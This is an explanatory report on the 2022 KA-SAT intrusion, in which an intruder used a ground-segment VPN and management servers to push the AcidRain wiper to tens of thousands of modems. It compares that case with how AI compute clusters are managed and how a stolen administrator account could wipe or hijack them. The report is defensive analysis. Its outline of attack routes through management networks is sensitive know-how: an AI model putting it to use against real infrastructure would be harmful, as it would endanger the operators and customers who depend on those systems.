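# The Viasat KA-SAT attack and the security of AI compute control planes

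## How satellite networks and AI clusters are managed from a distance

KA-SAT is a communications satellite, owned by the American company Viasat, that provides internet access to homes and businesses across Europe. In February 2022 an intruder broke into the ground network that staff used to run the service and, from there, wiped tens of thousands of customers' modems without tampering with the satellite. AI companies also run their machines from a distance, with tools that can restart, reconfigure or erase whole halls of servers. To judge whether an intruder could do the same to a cluster of AI chips, we need to know how people normally manage both kinds of system.

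Satellite networks and AI clusters both have two parts. The *data plane* does the work that customers pay for, such as carrying web traffic, training a model or answering prompts. The *control plane* is the set of systems that control what other machines run, how they are configured and when they update or erase themselves. A fairly small number of administrators use the control plane all day, and most customers never notice it.

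### The parts of a satellite broadband network

*Space Threat Landscape* (2025), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides satellite systems into space, user and ground segments. For a broadband service, the space segment is the satellite, and the user segment is mostly the dish and modem at each customer's home. The *ground segment* is the part of the operator's own system that is on Earth, made up of gateways, control centres, management servers and the networks joining them. A gateway is a large radio station that relays traffic between the satellite and the internet.

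A request for a web page travels from the modem up to the satellite, down to a gateway and out to the internet, and the reply comes back the same way. KA-SAT has an operations centre in Turin and ten gateways. Viasat owned this ground infrastructure in 2022, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran it day to day on Viasat's behalf, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

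Flying the satellite and managing the modems are separate jobs, though news stories about "satellite hacking" tend to blur them. *Satellite Ground Segment* (Lightman, Suloway and Brule, 2022), security guidance written for NIST, the US standards institute, covers the centres that send commands to a spacecraft and its instruments but excludes customers' equipment. *Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB); Second Generation DVB Interactive Satellite System (DVB-RCS2)* (ETSI, 2026), a public European standard for two-way satellite internet, describes the systems that manage the modems. A network control centre sends the signals that let many modems share one radio link. A network management centre oversees the whole system, including the level of service each customer has bought. ETSI assigns these functions to a "control plane" and a "management plane" respectively, but the broader computing sense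 of "control plane" includes both. The company that owns the two centres need not be the company that operates the satellite.

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a fault in the modems' software. The engineer logs in from an office or from home through a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network. The VPN leads to the *management network*, through which administrators and control-plane servers reach the machines they manage. On a management server, the engineer picks the new software version and chooses whether to send it to one model of modem, one country, or every modem. The server sends the file to a gateway, which transmits it via the satellite to the dishes. Each modem writes the new software into its flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, then restarts and reports its new version. The customer loses the connection for a minute or two. KA-SAT's modems were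 Viasat's own SurfBeam models, so the details there may differ from ETSI's standard.

ETSI's standard requires every compliant terminal to support remote software distribution of this kind. ETSI's 2020 companion volume describes the protocol, which includes a multicast address so that one transmission can serve many terminals. An engineer can therefore choose how many modems to update. *Reach* is the number of machines that one credential or command can affect. Long reach makes the business possible because the operator would otherwise have to visit every customer.

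The ETSI standard sets weaker security requirements for consumer terminals than for corporate ones. All terminals must support version 2c of SNMP, a common protocol for monitoring and configuring devices. This version uses a simple shared text string in place of a proper login. Version 3 adds real authentication and encryption, but it is mandatory for corporate terminals and optional for consumer ones. A firewall is also optional for consumer terminals. A home modem can therefore meet the standard and still depend heavily on the operator to keep intruders out of the management network.

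Some of these systems have since moved into rented data centres. The UK government's *Cyber risks of cloud computing in the ground segment* (2025) found that satellite operators were rapidly adopting cloud-based ground stations and ground software because these are cheaper and easier to scale.

### The layers of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers, usually with several AI chips (GPUs) each, joined by fast networks so that they work somewhat like one large computer. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) is a guide to setting up a GPU cloud provider, a company that rents out AI chips. Its example cluster has 1,024 chips in 128 servers. The largest clusters are far bigger but have much the same layers.

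The best public description of a cluster's overall layout comes from supercomputing. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), another NIST publication, divides a cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. It was written mainly for research machines, though it lists AI training among the uses, and commercial operators have borrowed most of the design.

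People enter through the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. Ordinary users arrive at a login node, a server from which they submit their work. In the arrangement Guo and colleagues describe, administrators go from the login node through either a bastion host (a hardened server that controls access) or a VPN with a separate login before they reach the management zone.

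The management zone contains the scheduler. If a researcher asks for 64 chips for three days, the scheduler finds free servers and starts the program on them. Patel and Nishball estimate that 70% of customers of the newer GPU clouds want Slurm, a scheduler from supercomputing, and 20% want Kubernetes, which comes from ordinary cloud computing and also assigns programs to machines. Most of the others install their own scheduler. A scheduler must be able to start programs on any server for any user. Guo and colleagues warn that an intruder who takes over such a process may gain its privileges.

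Below the scheduler, each server has a *BMC* (baseboard management controller), a small computer on the motherboard that can power the server on and off, reinstall its operating system and change its firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The BMC works even when the operating system has crashed. BMCs usually sit on a separate network. Patel and Nishball describe three networks in a typical cluster: one for the internet, the scheduler and storage; a very fast one for exchanging results between chips; and a slow "out-of-band" one for management. The out-of-band network connects the BMCs, power units, switches and cooling equipment. It is the cheapest of the three, and Patel and Nishball recommend generic switches for it.

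Some servers also contain a *DPU* (data processing unit), a network card with its own processor and operating system. A cloud provider can use it to separate its *tenants*, the customers who share its infrastructure, with rules that tenants cannot change from inside the server. Not every provider pays for DPUs. Patel and Nishball recommend leaving out the two in Nvidia's standard design because, they argue, GPU customers rent whole servers and have little need for them. This is reasonable advice on cost, but it makes the separation between customers depend on how well the provider has configured its switches.

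The monitoring system runs a small program on each server that reports temperatures, power use and errors to a collector, often Prometheus. Another program, Grafana, charts the data. Monitoring mostly involves reading data rather than sending commands, but the collector needs a route to every server, and its records amount to a map of the cluster.

Clusters that answer prompts rather than train models commonly have a model gateway in front. The gateway receives each prompt, checks the customer's key and passes the prompt to a suitable model. It belongs partly to the data plane because customer traffic runs through it. But it also controls where each prompt goes and often stores the keys to the model services behind it, so an intruder there could redirect prompts and might obtain those keys, as well as see the traffic.

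Suppose an administrator decides to reinstall a server that has been producing errors, which is a routine job. The administrator logs in through the bastion host and tells the scheduler to stop sending work to that server. A management server then instructs the BMC, over the out-of-band network, to restart the machine and load its operating system from the network instead of its own disk. The machine fetches a standard image, a complete copy of the operating system and its software, from storage in the management zone and overwrites the old installation. Configuration software applies the cluster's settings. Once the monitoring charts look healthy, the scheduler starts sending work again. The whole job is done without anyone entering the data centre, and the old operating system cannot prevent it.

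The administrator could have chosen all 128 servers. An intruder who could edit the central configuration record would have a subtler way to change every server. In the design Guo and colleagues describe, servers regularly check themselves against that record after installation and correct any difference. This keeps thousands of machines consistent, but it would also copy the intruder's change to all of them.

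### Why a stolen account's commands look legitimate

A modem or a server can check only where an instruction came from, not whether it is a good idea. It can check whether the instruction arrived over the management connection, whether it carries a valid password or key, and whether the digital signature on the file, the mathematical proof of who issued it, is correct. When an intruder has logged in with an administrator's account, the intruder's command passes these checks because the management server really did send it.

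This is why Viasat could describe the commands that destroyed its customers' service as "legitimate, targeted management commands". They were legitimate in form, but the intruder had no right to give them.

Signatures help with part of the problem, because a device that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer will reject an intruder's own version. But an intruder may be able to erase or overwrite stored data without new software, by using a function that the device already has for legitimate reasons.

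Some devices check much less than this. Bisping, Willbold and colleagues found that a widely used commercial satellite modem treated any signal it received as coming from a legitimate satellite. They tested attacks from a nearby radio transmitter, which are different from stealing an account, but clusters can place similar trust in whatever arrives by a certain path. On Linux, which most AI servers run, the "root" account can do anything. Guo and colleagues note that root on one computing server may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, depending on how the operator has set up the cluster.

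### Three weaknesses, and what it means to lose control

If checks at the receiving end cannot catch a stolen account, the damage depends on how much the account can do and where. Three weaknesses would increase that damage. Whether they recur in satellite networks and AI clusters should be tested against cases.

A *shared credential* is one password, key or token that several people, services or clusters use, so its theft exposes them all. In Patel and Nishball's example cluster, a thief who learns the password of one BMC can restart one server with eight chips. If a technician set the same password on every BMC, the thief can restart all 128 servers, which hold 1,024 chips.

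Nobody can run a large network without powerful remote management, so it is hard to call it a mistake. It becomes a weakness when a single account can send a destructive command to the whole fleet at once, with no limit on the number of devices, no required delay and no approval from a second person.

*Segmentation* means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the others. Where it is weak, an intruder can move from the first system they enter to others in the same organisation, which is called *lateral movement*. When Patel and Nishball tested GPU clouds, they found that some providers had misconfigured the separation keys on the fast network, so one customer's users could see other customers' servers. Seeing a server is far from controlling it, but these customers did not have the isolation they had paid for. Even careful operators can't separate everything.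 Guo and colleagues say that administrators' privileges over storage cannot, in general, be effectively separated from those over the computers it serves.

The three weaknesses are more dangerous together, because an attacker who steals a shared password usually also needs a network route to the machines that accept it. They can also occur separately. For example, an organisation with excellent segmentation may still give one administrator the power to erase everything.

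"Losing control" of machines can mean at least three things. The machines may stop working, as when a wiped modem can't connect or a wiped server can't train a model. Someone else may be able to command machines that still work, perhaps to copy a model or run their own programs on expensive chips, and the owner may not notice for weeks. Or the owner may be unable to restore the machines because the backups are gone, the management servers are down, or the only remedy is to send out new hardware.

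An intruder who erases a server disables it but does not gain secret control of it, and if the standard image survives, an administrator can have the server working again the same day. The data may be harder to recover. Guo and colleagues report that large clusters often do not back up users' data by default, so a company could recover every server and still lose months of a training run's saved progress. An intruder who secretly controls a machine is harder to detect. Pavur (2021) points out in *Securing New Space* that investigators who cannot physically reach a satellite have to trust, to some degree, what software on the compromised device reports about itself. A technician can reach a server in a data centre, but an administrator who inspects it only through its own software has much the same problem, because a server that looks healthy on the monitoring charts may still be under an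 intruder's control.

Three questions help compare a satellite network with an office network or a GPU cloud. The first is who could issue the command, counting every account, service and outside contractor with the power to do so. This list is usually longer than the list of staff who were supposed to have that power. The second is what stood between the entry point and the machines. A VPN login, a bastion host or a separate management network counts as a barrier only if intruders would have needed something they didn't already have to get past it. The third is whether the owner recovered the machines by remote command, by sending a technician, by replacing them, or not at all. This often depends on whether the recovery tools ran on the control plane that the intruder had taken.

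## The 2022 intrusion into KA-SAT and the wiping of the modems

Eutelsat launched broadband service from KA-SAT in 2011 and later formed a joint business with Viasat to sell the service. In April 2021, Viasat completed its purchase of that business, along with the satellite and the ground equipment. Skylogic was still running the ground segment day to day in February 2022, under a transition agreement that Viasat expected to end later that year.

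Viasat sold the service wholesale to distributors in each country, who resold it to households under the Tooway brand. Two Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine in March 2022 that the company did not necessarily know who the final customers were. These customers included the Ukrainian military, which had bought ordinary commercial service through the distributors.

A fibre ring joined the ten gateways to a core site in Turin, which held the control and management systems. This description comes from *An analysis of the cyberattack against ViaSat of February 2022* (Mura, 2024), a University of Bologna student paper that summarises two talks by Viasat staff. Skylogic managed two of the network's three partitions, and Viasat managed the third, which served airlines and governments. The Viasat staff added that Skylogic's system for managing modems also managed other Eutelsat networks, so an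 intruder there might have been able to reach well beyond KA-SAT.

### From the VPN to the modems

Most of what the public knows about the intruder's route comes from Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, who described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, somebody tried to log in to the VPN that led to the Turin management centre, but the first attempts failed. In coverage of the talk, The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023) says the attempts began at 5 p.m. local time, while CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* (2023) says about 6 p.m.

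A login eventually worked, about an hour after the first attempts according to Mura, though CyberScoop reported that it took hours. The intruder then left the session idle for a couple of hours, which may explain part of the difference.

According to Mura's reconstruction, the intruder logged in to a management server at the core site at 8 or 9 p.m. UTC with a different set of credentials. Over the next few hours, the intruder reached a system that staff used to diagnose modem faults. It showed how many modems were online and whether they were healthy.

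Around midnight the intruder moved again, to a file server that could send software to the modems. Thummala and Falco (2024), in *Hacktivism Goes Orbital*, also describe the intruder moving from the management server to the operations server and then to the file server. The intruder put a toolkit on the file server. Mura reports that it included scripts to survey the network and report results, and a program to destroy the contents of a modem's memory.

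At about 0302 UTC on 24 February, engineers at Viasat and Skylogic detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine. Around the same time, the number of modems online began to fall gradually. Then, in the 45 minutes after about 0415 UTC (6.15 a.m. in Kyiv), large numbers of modems across much of Europe left the network. A modem with a poor signal would normally keep trying to reconnect, but Viasat saw no attempts from these modems.

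Some modems may have failed later. One customer told Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, that a modem had failed at around 0800 UTC. Santamarta reported this in *VIASAT incident* (2022) on his blog, Reversemode, but could not explain the delay.

If The Record's starting time is right, about eleven hours passed between the first failed login and the first modems going missing, so Viasat might have had a chance to notice the intrusion. Mark Dankberg, Viasat's co-founder, said in Aviation Week's *Commercial Satellite Industry Prepares For More Cyberattacks* (2022) that the company typically monitored everything on its networks but "didn't have the capability in that case", because a third party was still looking after the customers Viasat had acquired. He believed the attack could have been prevented.

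Colaluca said that the attack made 40,000 to 45,000 modems inoperable, and that the network served 110,000 to 120,000 at the time. KA-SAT therefore lost about 33% to 41% of its modems. ENISA had reported at least 27,000 before Viasat gave its own range.

The speed of the attack matters as much as the total number of modems lost. Viasat has not said how many dropped off the network in the 45 minutes after 0415. If only half of the total did, the intruder was disabling between 440 and 500 modems a minute.

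Most of the wiped modems were outside Ukraine. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, but the attack still affected most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine.

### What AcidRain did to the flash memory

Without the software and settings in its flash memory, a modem cannot join the network, even if its electronics still work. A *wiper* is a program that destroys data or makes a device unusable, and the one used in this attack is named AcidRain.

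On 15 March 2022 somebody in Italy uploaded a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) analysed the file for SentinelLabs, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. They found a fairly simple program that deleted files, searched for the kinds of storage a modem or router might contain, overwrote or erased whatever it found, and restarted the device. Without its software, the modem could not start properly or reconnect.

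AcidRain tried many possible memory arrangements in turn, so its developers did not need to know how a Viasat modem arranged its memory. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen thought that the developers either did not know the modem's software well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment. An intruder who can make every modem run a program can use a crude one, so the attack needed skill mainly to gain that access. Colaluca said that the attackers understood the network deeply in some respects, but that in others "they took great advantage of the tools and capabilities that were in place".

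The evidence that AcidRain was the wiper is strong. Viasat's engineers examined several affected modems and found within 36 hours that something had overwritten their flash memory with a distinctive pattern. They later reverse-engineered the attackers' toolkit to check that it would produce this pattern, according to Saunders and Colaluca's *Defending KA-SAT*, the summary of a 2023 conference talk. Santamarta copied the memory of two modems of the same model, one wiped and one working, and found the destructive pattern in the wiped one. AcidRain produces the same pattern. Viasat then told journalists that the SentinelLabs analysis was consistent with its own findings.

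Santamarta called the wiped modem "effectively bricked", slang for a device that no longer works. Viasat said that the modems were "not permanently unusable" and that a factory reset could restore them. The two descriptions are compatible because AcidRain changed the contents of the flash memory but left the hardware intact, and Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronic components. Flash memory is rewritable, so a technician can make a modem work again by writing the correct software back to it.

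Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine that a software update could restore every terminal, but that many could no longer get online to receive one and would need a visit from support staff. A modem needs working software to receive an update over the satellite link, so the management system could not remotely repair the modems it had broken this way.

### Conflicts over the way in

In its first explanation, in March 2022, Viasat said the intruder had got in by exploiting "a misconfiguration in a VPN appliance", but it did not say what the misconfiguration was. Later that year, Andrea Valentino reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that, according to Eutelsat, the compromised VPN was in Turin. Viasat did not answer Valentino's questions about it.

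In 2023 Colaluca gave a somewhat different account. He said the intruder had tried several times to log in before finding a credential that worked, and that Viasat still did not know how the intruder had gained that first access. He said the attackers had not exploited default passwords or used a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Viasat had also investigated whether an insider was involved.

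The later account need not contradict the earlier one, because an attacker can use a working credential on a misconfigured VPN. For example, a company might require a password and a code from a phone, but have one VPN server set up to accept the password alone. A thief could then get in because of both the stolen password and the misconfiguration. Or an administrator might have forgotten to close a former contractor's account. Viasat has not said that either of these things happened at Turin.

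Santamarta found signs that Skylogic used VPN equipment from Fortinet, a security company whose products had been the target of several attack campaigns and leaks in 2021. He suggested, in what he called speculation, that "misconfigured" might be a euphemism for "unpatched", or that the attackers may have collected valid credentials in those campaigns. Colaluca's later remarks are consistent with both possibilities, since they rule out an unknown flaw but not a known, unpatched one, and a leaked password would be a working credential. Mura treats a stolen identity as the most probable explanation, but neither Viasat nor Eutelsat has confirmed where the credential came from.

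The sources for each version also have a stake in it. A failure at Skylogic's VPN is less embarrassing for Viasat than a failure in its own equipment, and the officials who spoke to Air Force Magazine were keen to say that Viasat's directly managed networks would have resisted the attack. They could still be right, and Eutelsat's statement that the VPN was in Turin, where Skylogic has its headquarters, supports their account of the location.

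### Conflicts over how the wiper reached the modems

The 2022 and 2023 accounts are harder to reconcile on software updates. In March 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence so far that the attackers had used or compromised the standard processes for distributing modem software. In August 2023 The Record reported, from Colaluca's talk, that the attackers had reached a server that delivered software updates, which let them deliver the wiper.

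The two accounts could both be true if the intruder used the server that distributes updates but bypassed the usual release procedure. When a company releases new modem software, its staff usually prepare the file, test it, sign it and schedule it for certain modems. An intruder on the distribution server could skip those steps and use only the server's connection to the modems. Viasat's denial in 2022 was limited to "standard" processes in normal operations, so it might still be accurate. Alternatively, investigators may have learned more after March 2022, when their work was unfinished. The 2023 account is more specific and is the better guide to the intruder's route. Careful rules for approving updates offer defenders little protection if somebody can log in to the machine that sends the updates and ignore the rules.

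Viasat's first account also left out the wiper. The company described management commands that overwrote key data, but Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen doubted that legitimate commands alone could do so much damage. They proposed that the attackers had used the management system to push a wiper to the modems. They called this a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

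Viasat accepted the analysis but rejected the label. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *New 'AcidRain' malware may be connected to Viasat attack* (2022), the company said that AcidRain was the destructive program "run on the modems using a legitimate management command". This clears up most of the confusion, since it means the attackers used an ordinary command to start their own program.

Whether this was a supply-chain attack depends on the definition. In the broad sense, the term fairly describes what happened to customers, such as a household in Germany that received malware from the company that supplied its internet connection. But people often use the term more narrowly, for tampering with a product before it reaches the customer. Viasat found no tampering with its official software or with the manufacture of the modems, so it has the better case that this was not a supply-chain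 attack in the narrow sense. Under either definition, the attack came through the management network.

Santamarta also examined the working modem, whose software seemed to date from late 2017. The software could check the signature on a complete firmware update, depending on how the operator had configured the modem. But it also had a function that let a management server install and run a program without a signature check. Checking firmware signatures protects a device much less if it will run other programs unsigned. Santamarta noted that the function resembled what the attackers had done, although he said he was not implying they had used it. His finding is evidence of a weakness in the modem's design, but it does not establish the method of attack.

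The sources also disagree about how precisely the attackers chose their victims. Mura writes that they could select the satellite's coverage areas, each about 250 kilometres across, and that they wiped only modems in Ukraine and nearby. That claim is hard to believe as stated, because Viasat reported heavy losses across Europe and Santamarta's wiped modem came from a remote part of a Nordic country. Santamarta inferred from the spread that the intruder had probably used an ordinary protocol for managing home modems, because he thought that one with the deepest access to the ground stations could have confined the attack to Ukraine.

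His argument assumes that the attackers wanted to avoid damage elsewhere, but they may not have cared. Colaluca said only that most of the affected modems were in "specific regions" or belonged to certain groups of customers. The attackers seem to have been able to choose which modems to hit to some extent, but the public evidence does not show how precisely.

### Remote management gave one intruder a whole fleet

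Powerful remote management is the easiest of the three weaknesses to establish, because Viasat, its critics and the outside researchers all agree on it. The attackers used a normal management function to run a destructive program "on a large number of residential modems simultaneously", in Viasat's words.

The attackers may have been able to wipe more modems than they did. According to Mura, the diagnostic system gave access to all the modems online, so the 40,000 to 45,000 wiped may be only the ones that the attackers chose or that their commands happened to reach.

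Viasat and Skylogic needed remote management to run the network, but Viasat's public accounts mention no limits on it, such as a cap on the number of modems per command, a delay before a large change or a requirement that a second person approve it. Such controls may have existed and failed, or the intruder may have bypassed them. The 45-minute collapse suggests that none of them were working that night.

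In *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues (2023) compiled more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents and found that attackers increasingly break into ground segments, as they did with KA-SAT, one of the paper's two case studies. A spacecraft is hard to reach and often has few functions that an intruder could use against customers, whereas ground management servers have those functions built in.

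### One partition failed and another held

The VPN gave the attackers access to what Viasat called the "trusted management segment", and they moved from there to a separate segment for operating the network. Mura adds that they first passed through a buffer zone between the internet and the internal systems. KA-SAT did have segmentation around its management servers, but the attackers got through it in one evening.

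Santamarta told Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise an entire network from a single point of access. Gregory Falco, who had studied the attack at Johns Hopkins University, argued for "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. He said the VPN break-in "wouldn't have mattered" if Viasat had verified that each command was genuine.

This is probably too confident, because commands from a stolen account look genuine. Zero trust would help if the check required something the intruder lacked, such as a physical security key or a colleague's approval, but much less if it only required the same password again. More security controls also mean less accessibility, as Melody Champlin of the security company IronNet told Valentino, and a satellite operator's staff need to reach faulty equipment quickly.

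The separation between groups of customers worked better. Viasat reported that every modem that dropped offline in the mass outage belonged to one consumer partition, and that the attack did not affect the airline and government users it managed directly. Those users shared a satellite with the households that lost service, which makes this the best evidence in the case that dividing a network can limit an attack.

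It is not conclusive evidence, because nobody has said whether the intruder tried to reach the third partition. A Viasat official claimed that the controls on the company's own networks "would have stopped this", but an attack on a different network does not test those controls. The attackers may also have had little need to go further, since the consumer partition already carried some of Ukraine's military traffic. The same uncertainty applies to the second partition that Skylogic ran. Viasat attributed the losses to only one consumer partition, which could reflect either a working barrier or the attackers' choice.

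Viasat's later changes suggest what it considered inadequate. Phil Mar, chief technology officer of its government business, said in Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned on Cybersecurity* (2025) that the network already had segmentation among users and that the company had since strengthened it. Viasat also tightened administrators' access to the systems that manage modems. Mar described the old ground segment as "a key area of vulnerability". These changes don't prove what went wrong, because a company can improve a control that was already adequate. But they fit the route Colaluca described, in which the weak point was the path from an administrator's login to the modem servers.

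### No public evidence of a shared administrator credential

The public record does not establish that the intruder found a single password that gave access to everything. Colaluca spoke of a credential that worked on the VPN, but neither The Record nor CyberScoop reported him saying that several people or systems used it. It could have belonged to one person or to a whole team of engineers.

According to Mura's paper, the intruder used different credentials for the management server than for the VPN. If this is right, the VPN login alone was not enough to control the modems, and the simplest version of the shared-password theory is wrong. The paper is a student's summary of conference talks, so it deserves less weight than a forensic report. Even if the detail is correct, several administrators may have shared the second set of credentials, or one account may have worked on both the management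 server and the file server.

Colaluca's statement about default passwords does not settle the matter either, because people can share a password that is not a default. A default password is one the manufacturer sets and every buyer receives. A team can replace it with a long, unusual password and then give that password to twenty people.

The ownership arrangement gives some reason to suspect that Skylogic's administrators shared accounts. Santamarta pointed out that ground station operators, service providers, distributors and resellers all need certain kinds of access in a wholesale satellite business, and companies in that position sometimes share accounts for convenience. This does not show that Skylogic's administrators did. An intruder who had stolen two individual accounts, each belonging to one engineer, could have followed the same route and wiped the same modems. Outsiders cannot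 tell which happened without knowing who held the credentials for the VPN and the management server, which neither Viasat nor Eutelsat has published.

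## Recovery, spillover and attribution after the KA-SAT attack

The mass disconnection of modems on 24 February 2022 took about 45 minutes. Viasat and its distributors then needed weeks to get customers back online, and the attackers were still working against them for much of that time.

### Keeping modems off the network

A modem that loses its connection has to contact the network's servers before it can rejoin. The attackers overwhelmed those servers with traffic in a *denial-of-service attack*. In a Black Hat talk reported by CyberScoop, Colaluca said the servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. KA-SAT served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, so the load was roughly the same as if nearly every modem had asked to rejoin in that time.

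The flood made little difference to the wiped modems, which had no working software and did not try to reconnect. It affected the surviving modems, because any that dropped off the network could not rejoin it. It also threatened the repair work, because replacement modems also had to join the network.

Viasat said that for several hours, as staff worked to force malicious modems offline, others took their place. The Record reported that the attackers took over thousands of modems to create this flood of traffic. In a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) think it likely that the attackers started the flood with the same management commands that started the wiper. Nobody has published forensic evidence of this, but an intruder who could already run programs on the modems could easily have recruited them this way.

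Viasat's 2022 timeline puts the flood before the wipe. *Hackers who crippled Viasat modems in Ukraine are still active* (Bing and Satter, 2022) likewise reported that the flood began about an hour before the mass failure, although press coverage of the 2023 talk described it as a second attack that followed the wipe. The new information in 2023 was that, once Colaluca had put measures in place to stop the flood, the attackers switched to particular terminals and tried to keep those offline. He said this took "highly technical knowledge of our network"; the wiper, by contrast, was crude. Viasat could not determine which modems the attackers were after.

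On 29 March, nearly five weeks after the wipe, a Viasat official told Bing and Satter that the attacker was still changing the pattern of traffic to test the company's new defences. Viasat reported the next day that the network had been "fully stabilized within several days". Both can be true, since a network can carry most customers' traffic while its staff fend off an attack. Stabilizing the network did not, however, restore service to households whose modems had stopped working.

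### Replacing modems for customers Viasat did not know

Some modems received a software repair over the satellite link, but the rest had to be handled in person. By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors, equal to 67% to 75% of the number wiped, though some may not yet have reached customers.

Viasat replaced modems that a factory reset would have revived. It said that new ones were the most efficient way to restore service, presumably because swapping a modem is quicker than collecting it, rewriting its memory and sending it back. Officials described the damage as more severe. Rob Joyce, then the director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out", in a Reuters interview carried in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). The UK government's *Russia behind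 cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* quotes Viasat as saying that the terminals "cannot be repaired". That contradicts the company's own report, which is the better guide to the modems' condition because Viasat's engineers had examined them.

Viasat also had trouble finding the people who needed help and had to rely on its distributors to identify whose modems had failed. Colaluca said a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us". Airlines and governments around the world wanted to know whether the attack had reached their networks, and some foreign security agencies asked for hourly updates. Viasat eventually dealt with customers and partners itself and relied on the NSA to deal with governments.

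A company spokesperson said the recovery prioritised critical infrastructure and humanitarian assistance, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a summary from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. That order was sensible but hard to follow for a company that did not know which of its modems served critical infrastructure.

It is unclear when the last customers got back online. Resellers told Reuters that some modems were still offline more than two weeks after the attack. CCDCOE says thousands of customers were still offline in May 2022, but it cites press reports from March, so the May date is doubtful. The Record reported from Colaluca's talk that thousands of the wiped modems never worked again, which would be unsurprising if their owners had received new ones.

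Recovering the modems was harder than wiping them because Viasat could not deliver most of the repairs through the route the attackers had used. An administrator can still reach a wiped AI server through its BMC, but KA-SAT's modems apparently had nothing similar. A company could therefore recover a wiped cluster much faster than Viasat recovered its modems, unless the intruder had also taken over the BMCs.

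### Wind turbines that ran without supervision

The best-known damage outside Ukraine was to the communications of Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, had lost remote monitoring and control. The turbines used KA-SAT through Euroskypark, a provider that served wind farms in areas without mobile coverage, according to pv magazine's *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022).

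The word "paralyzes" in that headline is wrong. Enercon said in a statement published by Evwind, a wind industry news site, that the turbines were still generating electricity in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. The outage had cut only the link between the turbines and Enercon's service department. Grid operators could still order the turbines to reduce their output if necessary. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, expected no effect on grid stability because these operators had redundant communications.

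The wiped modems stopped working, but the turbines connected through them lost only remote supervision. Each turbine had an on-site controller and did not need remote instructions to generate electricity. Enercon's staff had lost SCADA, the system they used to monitor the turbines remotely, so the company asked owners to report irregularities and faults. A turbine that stopped with a fault might stay stopped until somebody noticed, and more such faults can build up the longer an outage like this lasts.

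The turbines kept running, and there is no sign that anyone else could command them, so this was a milder loss of control than a stolen administrator account makes possible. A GPU server cut off from its monitoring system might likewise continue a training run for some time, though its administrators could not see whether it was overheating. The data plane can keep working when the control plane fails, provided that the machines have what they need locally and nobody sends them a destructive command first.

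Restoring supervision of the wind farms was slow. By 22 March, Enercon had reconnected 677 farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, 1,217 farms and over 95% of the turbines were back online, Enercon reported in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Service teams replaced the satellite modems at some farms and connected others by mobile network, so at least some sites could have had a mobile link before the attack.

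Enercon said many wind farms had no backup connection. It began preparing kits to give existing turbines a backup over mobile networks, and advised customers to plan for one in new projects. The grid operators, who already had redundant links, never lost access to the same turbines.

### Dispute over the military effect

Reuters reviewed government contracts showing that KA-SAT connected Ukrainian military and police units, and many commentators assumed that the outage had badly hurt the army in the first hours of the invasion. The most quoted evidence came from Victor Zhora, deputy head of Ukraine's state service for communications security, who told reporters on 15 March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war".

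Zhora later rejected the usual reading of that remark. He told the journalist Kim Zetter, in an interview published in Zero Day as *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the army relied mainly on landlines and had satellite links as a backup. The attack took away the backup but did not stop forces from coordinating with each other or with the country's leaders. Kerttunen and colleagues date the interview to September 2022.

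Some readers told Zetter that Zhora had contradicted himself. She checked her recording of the March briefing and found that his answer had not mentioned the military, so he may have meant communications in general. Others pointed out that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, and that a backup matters most when the enemy is jamming the radios. Zhora stood by his account. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military also told Zetter that it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to have a huge effect, and that mobile networks had stayed up.

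Statements by Ukraine's allies do not establish whether the attack disrupted Ukrainian military communications. On 10 May 2022 the European Union said that the attack had "a significant impact", disrupted public authorities, businesses and users in Ukraine, and facilitated the invasion. Its statement, which appears in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), does not mention a loss of military communications. On the same day the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022) that Russia had acted "to disrupt Ukrainian command and control". This claim is about Russia's intent and could be correct even if the attack failed.

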